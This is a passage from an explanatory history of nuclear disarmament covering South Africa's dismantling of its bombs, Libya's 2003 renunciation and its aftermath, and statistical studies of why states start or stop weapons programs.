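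De Klerk was agreeing to both foreign demands at once, to sign the NPT and to end apartheid, which removed the obstacle that had blocked every earlier attempt at a bargain. That December, American, British and Soviet officials confirmed that they could offer little for an NPT signature while apartheid remained.

Different writers date the end of the program to November 1989 or February 1990 because they count different steps.

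| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1989 | De Klerk announces his decision to a few colleagues and asks for a plan |
| November 1989 | He approves the plan in principle; the Y-plant stops making weapons uranium |
| 1 February 1990 | The Y-plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | He signs the written order to dismantle the weapons |
| July 1990 | Technicians start on the first bomb |
| June 1991 | The dismantling is essentially complete |
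| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last weapons uranium returns to the AEC |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA |

The Wilson Center has published the signed order as *Republic of South Africa, 'Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons'* (1990). Stumpf treats its date, in February, as the official end of the program, but the decision is better dated to the previous November, since the order put into effect a choice already made.

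De Klerk chose to dismantle one complete bomb at a time, so South Africa kept a working weapon almost to the end. The technicians could have disabled the whole arsenal faster by first destroying half of every bomb. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist whom De Klerk appointed to audit the work, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to losing what they had built. Meanwhile, De Klerk was assuring Washington of his commitment to disarmament. In his *Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush* (August 1990), he raised the possibility of declaring South Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

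### The plan to hide the past

The government meant to conceal that the bombs had ever existed. Richard Carter, a foreign ministry official, explained the plan on 17 November 1989 after a meeting with the AEC. Even three years of cleaning would leave traces of weapons-grade uranium in the Y-plant, and inspectors would detect them. The AEC therefore proposed to admit enriching uranium to weapons grade but deny making weapons from it. Technicians would melt down the bomb cores, and officials would destroy some of the records. De Klerk accepted the plan that month.

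Stumpf and Nic von Wielligh, another senior nuclear scientist, later explained the secrecy by pointing to Iraq, where inspectors were destroying nuclear equipment in 1991. They feared that the world would treat South Africa as a second Iraq. This may explain why the government kept quiet when it joined the NPT, but it cannot explain the original plan, which predates Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A more general fear of punishment fits the dates better. De Klerk also worried about white opponents of reform. According to van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, he waited until 1991 to join the treaty partly because the far right might see signing it as a sellout.

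The cover story lasted until 1993. By then, according to *South Africa comes clean*, the ANC and American officials were suggesting that South Africa might have hidden bomb components. On 24 March de Klerk told parliament about the six bombs and said "we are concealing nothing". The same day, according to Barletta and Ellington, officials destroyed the last papers on how the government had made its nuclear policy. South African History Online puts the total destroyed at about 12,000 documents, so historians rely heavily on participants' selective recollections.

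### Four motives

De Klerk said publicly that South Africa gave up its bombs because the threat had receded. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola agreed that 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia, which South Africa ruled, would become independent. De Klerk also cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, but that came on 9 November 1989, about two months after he had told his colleagues that South Africa would dismantle its bombs.

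Despite the peace, South Africa was still funding new weapons laboratories in 1988 and 1989 and built another warhead in 1989. Babbage argues that keeping a small, secret and cheap arsenal would not have put the country in danger. The calmer border mattered mostly because it weakened the case for keeping the bomb. De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that it had "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. By the time of that decision, Armscor had lost some of its own enthusiasm for the bomb and saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems.

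Documents from the time give stronger evidence that South Africa wanted to rejoin the international community. In September 1988, three months before the Angolan agreement, the foreign ministry wrote in a memorandum that the bomb had not stopped ANC attacks or sanctions and had made the country more isolated. It asked who such a weapon could be used against in "the sparsely populated openness of Africa". It also doubted the plan to alarm the Americans, because superpowers that learned of the bomb might strike first. Pik Botha later said that he had urged both presidents to dismantle the weapons, and van Wyk and Möser think that he or his top official probably wrote the memorandum. De Klerk instructed Stumpf to gain as much international credibility as possible from joining the NPT.

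Babbage argues that ending apartheid would have been enough to get sanctions lifted. The five conditions President George H. W. Bush gave de Klerk for lifting the Anti-Apartheid Act's sanctions all concerned political reform, not nuclear weapons. But joining the NPT brought other benefits, including nuclear trade and a place in the IAEA. A secret arsenal could also have ruined the country's new reputation if exposed.

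De Klerk said that he had disliked the bomb ever since he learned of it as minister responsible for energy. In his Gulf News article, *South Africa*, he called the thought of using it on neighboring countries "too appalling to be contemplated". Van Wyk and Möser write that he "played the moral card", and list him as a member of the cabinet committee that ran the program under P. W. Botha. The program kept growing in those years. His dislike helps explain why he acted so quickly once he had the power. According to Babbage, he picked a chairman for the review committee who he knew opposed the program.

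The most awkward explanation is that white leaders destroyed the bombs so that a black government would not inherit them. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* reports that de Klerk denied this, but casts doubt on whether the security services thought the same way. Niel Barnard, then head of national intelligence, called the prospect of an ANC bomb "an important reason" for dismantling the arsenal and said he had worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Richard Carter's memorandum of November 1989, which is better evidence than either man's memory, records that the AEC wanted to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might take power.

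Babbage considers this the main motive. She argues that de Klerk used the NPT to bind his successors, much as new democracies sign human rights treaties to constrain later governments. The government kept the several hundred kilograms of uranium from the bombs, and the ANC inherited it in 1994. By then the uranium was under IAEA inspection, and a new government could not have used it for weapons without breaking or leaving the treaty. A government determined to deny the ANC any chance of building a bomb would have sold the uranium abroad or diluted it. Keeping it under inspection fits Babbage's argument about binding successors better than the simpler claim that de Klerk wanted to leave them no material for a bomb.

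Stumpf agreed with de Klerk that distrust of the ANC was not the reason for dismantling the arsenal. He said that the handover from a white minority to a black majority was already complicated, and asked, "How would you hand the bombs over?" On this account, de Klerk could honestly deny fearing an ANC bomb and still have destroyed the arsenal because he was about to lose control of the state. Pauly also treats the end of apartheid as the immediate cause. It gave de Klerk a reason to act soon and made foreign acceptance possible. Without it, a milder version of P. W. Botha might have kept six bombs in a vault for years, whatever happened in Angola.

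Babbage also discusses a claim that the United States threatened to treat South Africa as a hostile nation unless it disarmed before the ANC took power. She notes that much of this story comes from one scholar, Renfrew Christie, so it is hard to give the claim much weight.

### Checking a program that no longer existed

The first IAEA team arrived in November 1991. Besides making the usual check that the country's declaration was correct, inspectors had to establish that it was complete, although the Y-plant had run for fifteen years without inspection. Von Wielligh compared the declaration at the first official meeting to a "corpse with a dagger in its back" that everyone avoided looking at. It listed a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, but nobody asked what the uranium had been for, and the NPT did not oblige South Africa to say.

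The inspectors relied mainly on accounting for uranium-235. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must come out in the enriched product or the waste, apart from what stays in the equipment. South African staff had measured the valuable product carefully but the waste only roughly, and there was so much waste that small errors mattered. In 100 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the share of uranium-235 amounts to 50 kilograms, about as much as one South African bomb contained.

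The totals in South Africa's uranium accounts did not match. IAEA inspectors checked old operating logs, electricity records going back to 1980 and new samples, and found them consistent with the declared output. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete and attributed the mismatch to poor measurement of the waste.

The same report shows how much inspectors can miss. In the Kalahari, the team visited a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor and was told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. It was almost certainly the shed that South Africa had built over one of the test shafts in the late 1980s. At Pelindaba, the team saw Building 5000, which the AEC described as an abandoned research facility. Scientists had once briefly started a chain reaction there in a bomb's uranium to check the design. Stumpf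 later said of the inspectors, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," but what they were told in the Kalahari seems to contradict him.

After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added weapons specialists to the team and gained access to the bomb plant. The team compared the AEC's records of uranium sent to Armscor with the records of what came back, and concluded that all of it had returned. In July 1993 they watched Armscor fill the test shafts with concrete. The agency formally confirmed the dismantling in August 1994.

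Proving that no uranium was missing took much longer. The mismatch probably came from drums of waste whose contents staff had estimated from averages. Over the following years, workers opened, measured and classified every drum. The IAEA could not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Inspectors who had been present from the start could have measured the waste as the plant produced it.

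South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programs. No international body verified the end of either, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

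## Libya trades away its nuclear program in 2003

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program, whereas South Africa had taken its bombs apart in secret and admitted to them later. Libya's program had never produced a bomb or any enriched uranium. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to end it after nine months of secret talks with American and British intelligence officers. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, and Vice President Dick Cheney called Libya's decision a by-product of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Martin Indyk, who had negotiated with Libya for President Bill Clinton, replied that Gaddafi had offered in 1999 to end his weapons programs.

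### A plan more than a program

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, says the nuclear project is "better described as a plan than a program". Pauly quotes her in his chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, but argues that Gaddafi thought the program was real and advancing.

Libya bought most of its later equipment from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb program who ran a black market in nuclear technology. It mainly bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. An enrichment plant links many centrifuges in chains called cascades. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists what Libya had obtained.

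| Needed for a uranium bomb | What Libya had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger | A working plant to process it |
| Uranium gas for the centrifuges | About 2 tonnes, imported in 2000 and 2001 | A way to make more |
| Older centrifuges | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more | A complete cascade |
| Advanced centrifuges | 2 machines, and many parts from an order for 10,000 | The rotating parts for the rest |
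| A weapon design | Documents from Khan's network | The ability to design or make the components |

Libya also lacked trained staff. In the late 1970s, an IAEA mission found equipment idle because nobody could operate it. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer writes that scientists often did not come to work, and that the government had so few it could not easily fire them. Technicians left some equipment unopened for fear that the unsteady electricity would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the country's research reactor. She blames the way Gaddafi ruled, because he had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s and nobody could manage a complicated project or tell him clearly how it was going.

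Hart and Kile agree in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Khan's shortcuts did not bring Libya much closer to a bomb.

Senior Libyans said otherwise. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, the head of the program, both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold, though both had reason to exaggerate the value of what their country had given up. But Libya paid Khan $100–200 million for a complete centrifuge plant in late 2001 or early 2002, which suggests that its leaders believed in the program. American intelligence also took it seriously. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* reports one estimate that Libya could have built a warhead by 2007.

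Libya fits the definition of renunciation only loosely, because it probably could not have built the weapon it renounced. But Gaddafi's reasons for giving up the program depended on what he believed about it, and he seems to have thought he was surrendering something valuable.

### Why Gaddafi wanted a bomb

Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and began seeking a nuclear bomb the following year. He wanted Libya to lead the Arab world and to counter Israel's nuclear weapons, but he had no military plan for using a bomb. He recalled in 2004 that nobody at the time had considered where or against whom Libya might use it: "All that was important was to build the bomb." He tried to buy a bomb from China, Pakistan and India, but all three refused. He also gave Pakistan's program between $100 million and $500 million in return for "full access", but seems to have received only training for some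 of his staff. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying a research reactor.

In April 1986 terrorists backed by Libya bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, killing three people. Ten days later American aircraft bombed Libya and hit one of Gaddafi's homes. The Soviet protection he had counted on did not come. From then on he wanted a bomb mainly to deter the United States. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking if his side had missiles able to reach New York. A senior Libyan official told Braut-Hegghammer that the air strikes had strengthened the government's commitment to the program.

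By the 1990s the program had also become something to trade. In December 1988 Libyan agents had blown up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing, Libya signaled to Washington that it might give up its nuclear program. The George H. W. Bush administration, under pressure from the victims' families, rejected these approaches. Libyan officials concluded that they had nothing to gain by disarming and perhaps a lot to lose. In 1995 the government went back to Khan. Gaddafi was now pursuing both a deal and a bomb, so that he would have the weapon if diplomacy failed.

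Diplomacy improved in August 1998, when the United States and Britain separated their demands. They did this partly because African and Arab states were losing patience with the UN sanctions. The UN would suspend its sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects in the bombing, while American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999.

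Secret talks with the Americans and British began the next month, and Indyk says that Libya offered at the first session to end its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. The Clinton administration did not pursue the offer. American intelligence saw no imminent threat, and the Lockerbie families wanted their case settled first. Washington suspended the talks in 2000, fearing a leak during the presidential election.

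Nobody ever found out whether Gaddafi's offer was sincere. Libya took delivery of its two advanced centrifuges that September and then ordered thousands more. The purchases don't prove the offer was insincere, since a bigger program would have been better insurance and worth more in a bargain. But Gaddafi risked little by making the offer as long as nobody asked to send inspectors.

### Nine months of secret talks

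The fullest account of the 2003 negotiations is *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017) by William Tobey, who served on the staff of Bush's National Security Council. It draws on memoirs and on interviews with nine former American, British and IAEA officials. Libya's side is less well documented, and nobody knows what happened to its government's records after 2011.

In early 2003 Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's external intelligence service, told the British intelligence service MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. They asked the British to involve the Americans. An MI6 officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began. Within a week President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair had agreed to test whether Gaddafi was serious. Bush gave the job to the CIA, which chose Stephen Kappes, a senior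 officer in its clandestine service, to lead it. His British counterpart was Mark Allen of MI6.

Kappes and his British colleague met Kusa in Geneva in mid-April. Kusa admitted that Libya had violated almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested that Libya would eliminate its programs but wanted a sign of good faith, and he did not mention inspections. Kappes said the United States would offer nothing until it could verify that the programs were gone. Meetings in May and August ended in the same disagreement.

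In early September Gaddafi received Kappes and Allen in the office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He ranted at them for nearly fifteen minutes, then said he wanted to "clean the file". But he angrily denied having the weapons. He ruled out inspections but said he might accept "visits" by technical experts.

Meanwhile, CIA agents inside Khan's network reported that centrifuge parts from Malaysia were on their way to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. On 3 October, with the consent of Germany and Italy, the authorities brought the ship into the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of the parts, which were listed as "used machine parts". John Bolton, the State Department's head of arms control, did not know about the talks and planned a press conference to celebrate the seizure, but George Tenet, the CIA director, stopped him.

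Four days after the seizure, the British told the Libyans privately what they had found. Kappes reportedly said to Kusa, "You are the drowning man and I am the lifeguard." The Libyans said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They then agreed to let American and British experts into the country.

The visit, from 19 to 29 October, was a partial success. Some of the Libyan staff suspected that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty and said as little as they could. The visitors got a few more admissions by packing their bags and threatening to leave. The Libyans discussed missiles and chemical weapons but maintained that their nuclear work was for electricity. During the visit Gaddafi asked Kappes whether the United States would keep its promises if he disarmed.

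On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, England, Kappes gave Kusa a CD. It contained a conversation that American intelligence had recorded in Casablanca in February 2002, in which Khan and Matuq discussed importing centrifuges and enriching uranium. Journalists found a Libyan transcript of the meeting after Gaddafi's fall. In it, Kappes says the information could be used against Libya in other circumstances: "Maybe Powell could talk about it in the UN." Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had made the case for invading Iraq at the UN in February 2003. Kappes then passed on a message in which Bush said he personally wanted friendship.

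The experts returned from 1 to 12 December, and this time the Libyans told them nearly everything. The Libyans admitted to wanting nuclear weapons, showed the experts Khan's warhead designs and acknowledged having about 25 tons of mustard agent.

On 13 December American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit. Gaddafi became nervous again, and the Libyans suggested postponing the announcement. At a club in London on 16 December, they presented a draft statement that did not mention weapons. They agreed to name each type only after six hours of talks. On 18 December Blair telephoned Gaddafi, who said that he did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington. He also feared that the United States would attack once he admitted to the programs. Blair promised that both governments would respond positively to a clear statement. The next day, after more argument over the wording, Libya's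 foreign minister read out the announcement, and Gaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

### How much the Iraq war explains

Gaddafi was afraid of the United States. He told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* in March 2003 that it would soon become clear whether Iran, Saudi Arabia or Libya was the next target. His foreign minister recalled that in 2001 Bush had warned Libya, through Algeria's president, that unless it got rid of its weapons, he would destroy them and everything else.

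The Libyans had already revealed their nuclear program to visiting experts when American soldiers found Saddam Hussein, and his capture made Gaddafi hesitate. Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came only five days after the capture, but this is the weakest version of the argument that the Iraq war led Libya to disarm.

The dates also fit poorly with the more plausible claim that the invasion itself changed Gaddafi's mind. He refused inspections from April to September 2003, just after the United States had shown that it could overthrow an Arab government in weeks, and he let the centrifuge shipments continue. Fear seems to have pushed him both toward giving up the program and away from it. Gaddafi told his foreign minister that the Americans "will laugh at us and document that we have WMD", and then use this as a pretext for war, as he thought they had done to Saddam. The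 attacks of 11 September 2001 had a similar effect. Libya offered to help the United States against terrorism and bought a centrifuge plant from Khan at about the same time.

Libya approached the British before the invasion of Iraq, and critics of the Iraq explanation often cite this as evidence against it. But anyone could see the war coming in early 2003, and the prospect of it may well have influenced the timing of the approach. An American official told Jentleson and Whytock that events in those years had "accelerated" Libyan decisions. The two scholars conclude that force was one factor but probably not the most important.

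Jentleson and Whytock give more weight to Libya's economy. In the mid-1990s, Gaddafi's advisers split between those who wanted foreign investment and those who wanted to keep defying the West. In 1998 he sided with the reformers and announced that "the fashion now is the free market and investments". Much of Libya's oil equipment was American, and sanctions kept out the spare parts. "We've had to go to junkyards to recondition discarded parts," the head of the national oil company said in 1999. By 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. Gaddafi also had enemies at home. He had survived an attempted coup in 1993, and al-Qaida hated his government as much as it hated the Saudi one.

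Libya's finances were improving when it agreed to disarm. Its oil revenue rose from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003. Sanctions explain why Gaddafi kept seeking a deal, since he could not modernize the oil industry without American companies, but not why he accepted inspectors in October 2003 after refusing them in September.

Pauly explains the decision through the assurance dilemma, arguing that Gaddafi already believed the threats and gave way only when he also believed that disarming would keep him safe. The Americans and British had dealt with Lockerbie separately, kept hard-liners such as Bolton out of the talks and told Israel nothing. They also revealed in private what they already knew, which showed Gaddafi that a confession would give them little new evidence to use against him. Saif al-Islam said afterward that the discreet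 handling of the *BBC China* had persuaded his father that he was "dealing with friends and sincere people". Pauly concedes that there is less direct evidence of how Tripoli saw these signals than of the efforts to send them.

The seizure of the ship also supports the reading that Libya gave up a program it no longer expected to complete. In late September Tenet had shown Pakistan's president stolen blueprints that proved what Khan was selling. By November the Libyans knew that the CIA had been listening to their only important supplier for at least a year and a half. Because the program depended on Khan for almost everything, it had little future, whatever Gaddafi thought of Bush's sincerity. Tobey emphasizes this explanation, arguing that the intelligence convinced the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed. Saif al-Islam had an obvious reason to prefer the account in which his father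 decided to trust a friend.

Exposure probably explains the October and November concessions at least as well as assurance does. Assurance is the stronger explanation for December, because Gaddafi had already revealed his secrets by then and still delayed the announcement until Blair told him how Washington and London would respond.

### Relief and regret

American and British teams flew the most sensitive equipment out of Libya in January 2004 and shipped out the rest in March. Donald Mahley, the American in charge, said that in the overwhelming majority of cases the Libyans quickly showed his team what it asked to see. But after Gaddafi's fall, the new government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

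Libya received its rewards in stages. The UN had formally lifted its sanctions in September 2003 after Libya agreed to compensate the Lockerbie families. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States abstained from that vote and kept its own sanctions because of Libya's weapons programs and history of terrorism. The United States began easing those sanctions in April 2004 and lifted most of the rest that September. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in June.

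Many Libyan officials were still disappointed. Those who spoke to Braut-Hegghammer in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated, she writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. They had expected a broad economic recovery that did not come. They also resented the talk, encouraged by the Bush administration during the 2004 election campaign, that Gaddafi had disarmed to avoid Saddam's fate.

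The Libyans had also wanted a guarantee that Gaddafi's government would survive. According to his son Saif al-Islam, one of Gaddafi's main worries in 2003 was that the West might one day support a popular uprising against him. The Americans never gave a guarantee in writing. Britain came closer in June 2006, when it and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other's territory or political independence.

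### The intervention of 2011

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011. His forces advanced on the rebels, and in March the UN Security Council authorized the use of force to protect civilians. The United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October.

The 2003 bargain played almost no part in President Barack Obama's decision to intervene. Pauly compared the memoirs of Obama and five of his advisers and found no sign that any senior official had raised it at the crucial meeting, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, who supported intervention, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates, who opposed it. *The New York Times* interviewed more than half a dozen participants and heard the same. Obama recalled only that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons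 to deter an American attack. The discussion moved on to the benefits of supporting pro-democracy protests. William Burns, who had negotiated with the Libyans for Bush and was at the State Department in 2011, wrote that Gaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

Pauly says that Britain and the United States both reneged. The charge is stronger against Britain, which had made a written promise, though its ministers could answer that the Security Council had authorized the use of force. Bush had promised Libya better relations, which is hard to read as a promise to stand by while Gaddafi attacked his own people. But a leader deciding whether to disarm has to consider what the next American president will do, and in 2011 nobody senior in Washington seems to have felt bound by Bush's promise, or even to have thought about it.

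It is less clear that Gaddafi died because he disarmed. Braut-Hegghammer thinks other countries would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. But her account of the program gives little reason to think Libya would have had a bomb by 2011. It would have had to replace Khan, whose network had collapsed, and train the engineers it had failed to train in thirty years. The mustard munitions Gaddafi had hidden did not deter anyone.

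### What North Korea and Iran say they learned

Saif al-Islam told Russian television in 2011 that the bombing was a good lesson never to trust NATO's members, because "over one night they change their mind". Other governments were already saying much the same, according to reactions Ludovica Castelli collected for the Stimson Center. North Korea called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 its state news agency said that Saddam and Gaddafi had met destruction after giving up their nuclear programs. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as Iran's supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his equipment to the West in return for encouragement, which he likened to giving a child candy. He said Iran had increased its nuclear efforts.

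These statements are better evidence of how governments justify their programs than of why they have them. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, when the Libyan deal still looked like a success. In 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief, so Libya's example had not made a bargain impossible. Iran did, however, keep its enrichment plants and could resume work if the deal failed. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, which gave Iranians who opposed compromise a more direct lesson than Libya's because the promise had been made to Iran itself.

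North Korea no longer presents its weapons as something it might trade. In September 2026 its foreign minister reaffirmed the country's will to keep them "through all ages" (Ayobami, *North Korea to keep nuclear weapons 'forever'*, 2026). A few days later a vice foreign minister, Kim Son-gyong, told the UN General Assembly that North Korea's nuclear status was permanently fixed (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026). He had taken much the same position the year before. The foreign ministry then issued a memorandum defending the arsenal with more recent grievances, including American withdrawals from arms control agreements and Washington's cooperation with South Korea and Japan on nuclear-powered submarines (The Korea Times, *N. Korea blames US for 'worse crisis' in nuclear order*, 2026).

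## What statistical studies of nuclear programs show

Libya, South Africa and Sweden each had several reasons to give up their nuclear weapons programs, and historians cannot test what each country would have done without one of those reasons. Statistical studies try to get around this problem by comparing many countries, including those that faced the same pressures and decided differently. Political scientists agree fairly well on what leads states to start nuclear weapons programs but much less on what leads them to stop, partly because so few have stopped.

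### Turning history into a table

Most of these studies begin with a table with one row for each country in each year. Four rows for South Africa and Libya might look like this.

| Country | Year | Stage | Under sanctions | In the NPT | Gave up that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1988 | Has weapons | Yes | No | No |
| South Africa | 1989 | Has weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Libya | 2002 | Pursuing | Yes | Yes | No |
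| Libya | 2003 | Pursuing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both countries were under sanctions in the year they gave up their programs and the year before, so a researcher can't tell from these rows whether sanctions mattered. Answering that question requires hundreds more rows from countries with and without sanctions.

Statistical studies usually classify states by the stages defined in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004). A state is exploring nuclear weapons if it has seriously considered building them but has taken no major step toward them. It is pursuing them if its cabinet has decided to go ahead, or if its engineers are working on a weapon or on technology that has no other use. It has acquired them once it has a weapon. Later researchers added reversal, in which a state moves back from a program or an arsenal.

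With a hazard model, researchers estimate the chance that a country will change stage in a given year if it has not done so already. The word "hazard" comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death, but in this field even giving up the bomb has a hazard. When the data are yearly, researchers often use a logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here p is the chance of a change in one year, and e is a fixed number, about 2.718. The variable x equals 1 if the condition under study is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant a sets the chance when x is 0, and the coefficient b sets how far the condition raises or lowers it. For any a and b, p stays between 0 and 1.

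Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, uses a model of this kind to study how states with weapons programs responded to foreign pressure and rewards between 1945 and 2012. "Roll-back" means any cut in a state's plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. For roll-back, the constant a is −3.41, and the coefficient b for having a nuclear cooperation agreement (a deal to help with civilian nuclear energy) is 0.59. Without an agreement, the probability p is 1 / (1 + e^3.41), or 3.2 percent a year. With one, a + b is −2.82, and p is 5.6 percent a year.

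A state without an agreement has a 3.2 percent chance of a roll-back in any one year, and a 28 percent chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.968¹⁰). With an agreement, the ten-year chance is 44 percent. This calculation sets every other condition in the model to zero and assumes that nothing changes for a decade. The 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement coefficient runs from about 0.14 to 1.04, so the ten-year chance with an agreement could be anywhere from 31 to 59 percent.

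### Which states start

Singh and Way studied data from 1945 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they were economically developed, lived in a threatening environment, had no security guarantee from a great power and were poorly integrated into the world economy. The results on threats and guarantees support Sagan's security model. The result on the world economy is closer to Solingen's theory of restraint.

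Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, separate starting a program from possessing a weapon, because a state needs a program before it can have a weapon. In their 2007 article, which covers 1939 to 1992, they found that security concerns and technical capability both made a program more likely, and that NPT members were less likely to start one.

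If technical capability matters, civilian nuclear assistance might bring a country closer to a bomb. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries receiving such assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to acquire weapons. He advised the United States and other suppliers to reconsider providing it.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, did not find that nuclear power stations make countries more likely to seek weapons. Twenty-eight countries had a power reactor running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. Only five countries began an energy program before pursuing weapons, and of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began pursuing them. Scholars still dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

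Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but argues that they make it politically harder. A power program attracts spies and inspectors, and it usually depends on imports. When he wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, so most of the others risked losing their fuel supply if they sought a bomb. Sweden fits this argument, because cheap American uranium led its engineers to abandon the reactors that would have suited a weapons program.

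Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right. A cooperation agreement may train scientists or provide a research reactor without leading to a power station. A country can then learn a good deal without coming to depend on foreign fuel.

### Which states stop

Scholars took longer to study why states stop. Müller and Schmidt (2010) made this a subject in its own right in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, which looked at "nuclear weapon activities", a looser category than weapons programs. *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones 2016) used a multistate model, which separately estimates a country's chances of starting a program, getting the bomb or giving up. In this model, the same condition can make opposite moves more likely, such as starting a program and giving one up.

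Statistical research has found that states with more nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, were more likely to pursue and acquire one, but also more likely to reverse course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state pursuing the bomb has a 4 percent chance each year of getting it and a 4 percent chance of quitting. If better nuclear plants raise both chances to 8 percent, the pursuit will probably end sooner, but the two outcomes will remain equally likely.

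Mattiacci and Jones explain the second half of this result by arguing that a government that keeps its plants and scientists can restart more easily later, so it gives up less by stopping. This is close to the hedging that Levite described, and Swedish officers seem to have reasoned the same way in 1965.

A state that ends its weapons program but keeps its plants intact may also keep some ability to deter others. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways an unarmed state can benefit politically from its nuclear program. It can threaten to build a weapon if others push it too far. It can warn an attacker that it would build one during a war and strike back later. Or it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. If these methods work, some of the states counted as reversals in the data gave up fairly little.

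The other surprising result concerns the nonproliferation regime, meaning the NPT and the inspections and trade rules around it. Mattiacci and Jones found that it discouraged states without programs from starting but made states that already had programs less likely to stop. One possible reason is that the treaty deterred all but the most determined governments from starting programs, and those governments were hard to stop. If so, the treaty could have produced this result without making any government more determined to continue.

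Fear of exposure is another possible reason, since a state that admits to a program must let in inspectors. But South Africa and Libya both stopped despite this fear, so it seems to explain secrecy and delay better than it explains a refusal to stop. The change in which states had programs is the simpler explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) keeps states from starting nuclear weapons programs. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on thirteen quantitative studies of the question. Six found less proliferation among states that had joined, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

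It is hard to tell whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty has prevented states from building bombs, mainly because states chose whether to join. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all had active weapons programs and stayed out of the treaty in its early years. Members would therefore have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had done nothing. Nearly every state now belongs, so there are few non-members left for comparison. CSIS asks in the title of one publication whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", a statistical term meaning that no amount of the available kind of data can answer it.

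### When an ally applies the pressure

Taiwan and South Korea are the clearest cases of a protector forcing an ally to end its nuclear weapons program. Both relied on the United States for their defense and had reason to doubt that American protection would last.

South Korea began its program after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops in 1971. President Park Chung-hee's government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. India's nuclear test in 1974 led American officials to examine such purchases more closely. In 1975 they warned Seoul that the plant would endanger its relationship with the United States, including American support for its nuclear power program. South Korea canceled the purchase early in 1976.

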